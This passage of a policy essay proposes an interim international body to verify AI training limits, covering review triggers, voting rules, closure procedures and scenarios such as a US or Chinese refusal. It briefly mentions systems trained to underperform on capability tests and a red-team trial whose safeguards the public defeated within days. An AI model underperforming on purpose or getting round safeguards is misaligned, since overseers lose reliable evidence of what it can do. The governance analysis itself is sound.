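A capability trigger might require a review when an AI system passes an agreed test, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack without help. Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument that a system that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A pass is therefore a good reason to hold a review but a poor basis for concluding that the system is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

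*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI verification with inspections under nuclear treaties, where inspectors could tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one by physical measurement. No method of examining an AI system yet produces evidence that all experts would accept. The safest certifier may therefore be a panel of testers from several countries, including the United States and China, in which any two national teams can trigger a review.

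Developers could game this trigger by training a system to do badly on the test or by keeping their best system away from the testers. The result also depends on who does the testing. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the system opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

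Serious incidents are easier for the public to understand but harder to count. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious users. If each one triggered a review, members would meet about once a day. The founders would need to set a threshold, such as a number of deaths or the failure of essential services in more than one country. An independent panel could then decide whether AI had caused the harm.

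A government might hide an incident to avoid a review, and Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could stage an incident. The incident channel planned by the United States and China would not solve either problem, because each side would choose what to report.

A new chip or training method should trigger a review when it changes what inspectors can detect. Staff could measure how much computing a fixed task requires and call a review when the amount has fallen tenfold since the last review. If the amount fell by a factor of three each year, this would take about 25 months. A single invention can cause nearly as large a drop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

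The staff's measurements would miss methods that a company kept secret. Chipmakers can also design products to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports in 2022. A review trigger based on a tenfold fall in the computing needed for a fixed task is harder to evade than a rule about particular chips.

A missed ratification date is the easiest trigger to certify, because the official who keeps the treaty's records only has to count ratifications. But a state could delay its own ratification to force a review and demand better terms. Founders can reduce this temptation by limiting the review to the interim body and excluding the treaty's obligations.

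### An illustrative design

The following design combines these rules for the sake of argument. It is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

Suppose nine governments set up an interim body in 2027 while they negotiate a treaty limiting large training runs. The members are the United States and China, two partners chosen by each, and three countries acceptable to both. They expect the treaty to take effect by the start of 2032.

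| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Research begins, with funding until the end of 2030 |
| 1 January 2029 | Inspectors begin visiting declared data centres |
| 30 June 2030 | Members vote on inspections for 2031–32 and research funding for 2031–33 |
| 31 December 2030 | Inspection powers lapse unless at least six members voted to renew them |
| 1 January 2032 | If the treaty is not in force, members begin a review |

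Research has no expiry date, but members fund it in three-year blocks. If they cannot agree on a new block, the previous year's budget continues for one more year. Six votes are enough to approve a budget, and no member pays more than 20% of it. The body keeps a reserve equal to one year's spending.

Inspection powers last two years at a time. Six of the nine members can renew them, but only on the existing terms. A state and its two partners have only three votes, so they cannot end the inspections by opposing renewal. Members vote six months before the powers lapse, which leaves time for another vote or an orderly closure if the first vote fails.

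The body has a closed list of four tasks: testing verification tools, keeping a register of declared data centres, checking chips at those sites, and comparing declared training runs with samples of the operators' records. Staff report technical findings and leave judgements about compliance to governments. Adding a task takes four steps:

1. A member or the head of staff publishes a proposal stating what access the task needs and who may see the data.
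2. An outside panel reports on its usefulness and risks within 60 days.
3. Members vote before the work begins, and approval requires seven votes, including those of the United States and China.
4. The new task lapses after two years unless the same majority confirms it.

The head of staff can immediately change a measurement method for 30 days, as in MIRI's draft, but cannot use this authority to enter new sites or collect new kinds of data. Each power can therefore still veto wider inspections but can no longer stop existing ones from continuing.

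The founding text also has to cover the body's closure, which Finke's recommendation omits. If the treaty takes effect, the body transfers its contracts, instruments and records to the permanent organisation at the end of that organisation's first conference. Staff keep their jobs for at least a year so that the new managers do not have to rebuild the teams.

If inspections end and no successor body takes over, inspectors have 90 days to remove or disable their equipment while the inspected country's technicians watch. Each country keeps its own raw records, and the body keeps only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A later inspectorate could then ask for the old records and use the fingerprints to check that they were genuine, although it could not recover any that a government had destroyed.

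Research results that are safe to publish go to national institutes. The reserve pays inspectors for six months after closure, and in return they may not work for an AI company or an intelligence service for a year.

### A ten-year delay

If the treaty took effect in January 2042 instead of January 2032, members would have to renew the inspection powers six times and the research funding four times. If each inspection renewal independently had a 95% chance of passing, the chance of all six passing would be about 74%. A failed vote would end inspections, but the engineers could continue working and the members could restore inspections later.

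If the date were missed, members would also have to review the body in 2032 and every three years after that. They would have to choose whether to continue inspections, narrow them or let them lapse. But the review, like the test-ban treaty's conferences, could not make anyone ratify.

The design would do worse at keeping inspections useful. For 13 years inspectors would check declarations without any binding limit on training, so a country could exceed the planned cap, declare it honestly and break no rule. The planned cap would also become outdated. If computing needs kept falling threefold each year, they would be about 59,000 times lower after the ten-year delay. Members would probably have to renegotiate the treaty before it took effect.

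### A refusal by Washington or Beijing

Suppose China and its two partners vote against renewal in June 2030. The other six members renew the inspection powers, but China then refuses visas to the inspectors. The United States would probably stop admitting them too, rather than open its data centres to international inspection while China's remained closed. Inspections could continue in the other seven countries, but those have much less of the computing power the treaty is supposed to limit.

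The voting rule would still preserve the body's trained staff, instruments and legal authority, so a later Chinese government could readmit the inspectors without negotiating a new mandate. If one power also stopped paying, the reserve could cover its share for five years, or both powers' shares for two and a half years if neither paid.

A power that wanted to end the body could put pressure on the three countries in the middle. It would need only one of them to join its group, because four refusals would leave five votes for renewal, which is too few. Removing the formal veto would therefore make these countries targets for trade threats or promises of aid, much as happened when the UN inquiry into Yemen came up for renewal.

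### Obsolete tools

Suppose developers learn to train advanced systems across many small sites that members do not have to declare. Inspectors keep visiting the large data centres and find nothing wrong. The tenfold trigger leads to a review, and the outside panel reports that the visits no longer detect the activity that worries governments.

Engineers could respond by changing their software or building new sensors. But entering the small sites would be a new task, and either power could block it. The country that was better at distributed training would have a strong reason to block it, and the other members might keep renewing inspections that falsely reassured them.

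Founders could add a rule that an inspection task lapses 12 months after the panel finds it ineffective, unless seven members vote to keep it. This would stop governments from relying on a useless check, but it would also free any government evading the check from inspection. No voting rule can avoid both problems if one power refuses to let inspectors update inspections as the technology changes. Before each renewal vote, staff should at least publish the types of violation they could miss.

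### Staff who exceed their mandate

Suppose inspectors sample network traffic to check a declared training run, then use the samples to investigate a cyberattack. Members never approved this second use, though the attack may be serious and the samples may help. Under the design, any member can complain to the outside panel, and the disputed activity stops for 14 days while the panel decides. If the panel finds the activity is outside the task list, staff need approval for a new task before resuming.

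A complaint can suspend only the disputed activity, not a task on the list. Otherwise a government could block an unwelcome inspection by filing a complaint that morning. Unlike MIRI's technical body, this body employs its own inspectors and bars them from passing raw data to any member.

The procedure works well when the host can see what inspectors are doing, for example when they install an unexpected device. It is weaker once data have left the site, because a complaint cannot recover a company's training methods after an inspector has copied them. The best protection is to collect less, for example by analysing the traffic inside the data centre and letting only the result leave. Some of the tools for this are still under development, which is a reason to begin inspections with chip counts.

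### Would either power give up its veto?

The design depends on the United States and China accepting that other countries can renew inspections against their wishes. Both already belong to the OPCW and the test-ban commission, where a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance. But chemical plants and seismic stations are less central to their rivalry than AI is. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows the president to deny an inspection on national security grounds.

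Even the advocates of strict limits seem to doubt that the two governments would accept majority rule for AI. MIRI's earlier text let a majority of the council approve technical changes, while the later draft gives both powers a veto over them. Scher and colleagues attribute the council's composition to "the underlying geopolitical realities". President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so it is hard to imagine his government agreeing to the six-vote rule.

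Finke cites an estimate that American AI models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average. American companies would therefore worry more about inspectors learning their methods, while China might fear that prolonged restrictions would preserve the American lead.

If the body had only these two members, no voting rule could solve the problem. If renewal required both votes, either member could block it, and if it required only one, either could prolong inspections against the other's will. An intermediate rule would be possible only if other countries also had votes, and both powers would have to trust at least some of those countries.

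A delayed veto might be easier for both powers to accept, because it would take away very little of their control. Either power could refuse renewal, but inspections would continue on the existing terms for 12 months. The members would then vote again, and only a second refusal would end inspections. The delay would protect the body from a short quarrel and give other governments time to negotiate, but a determined power could still end inspections after a year or shut out the inspectors sooner.
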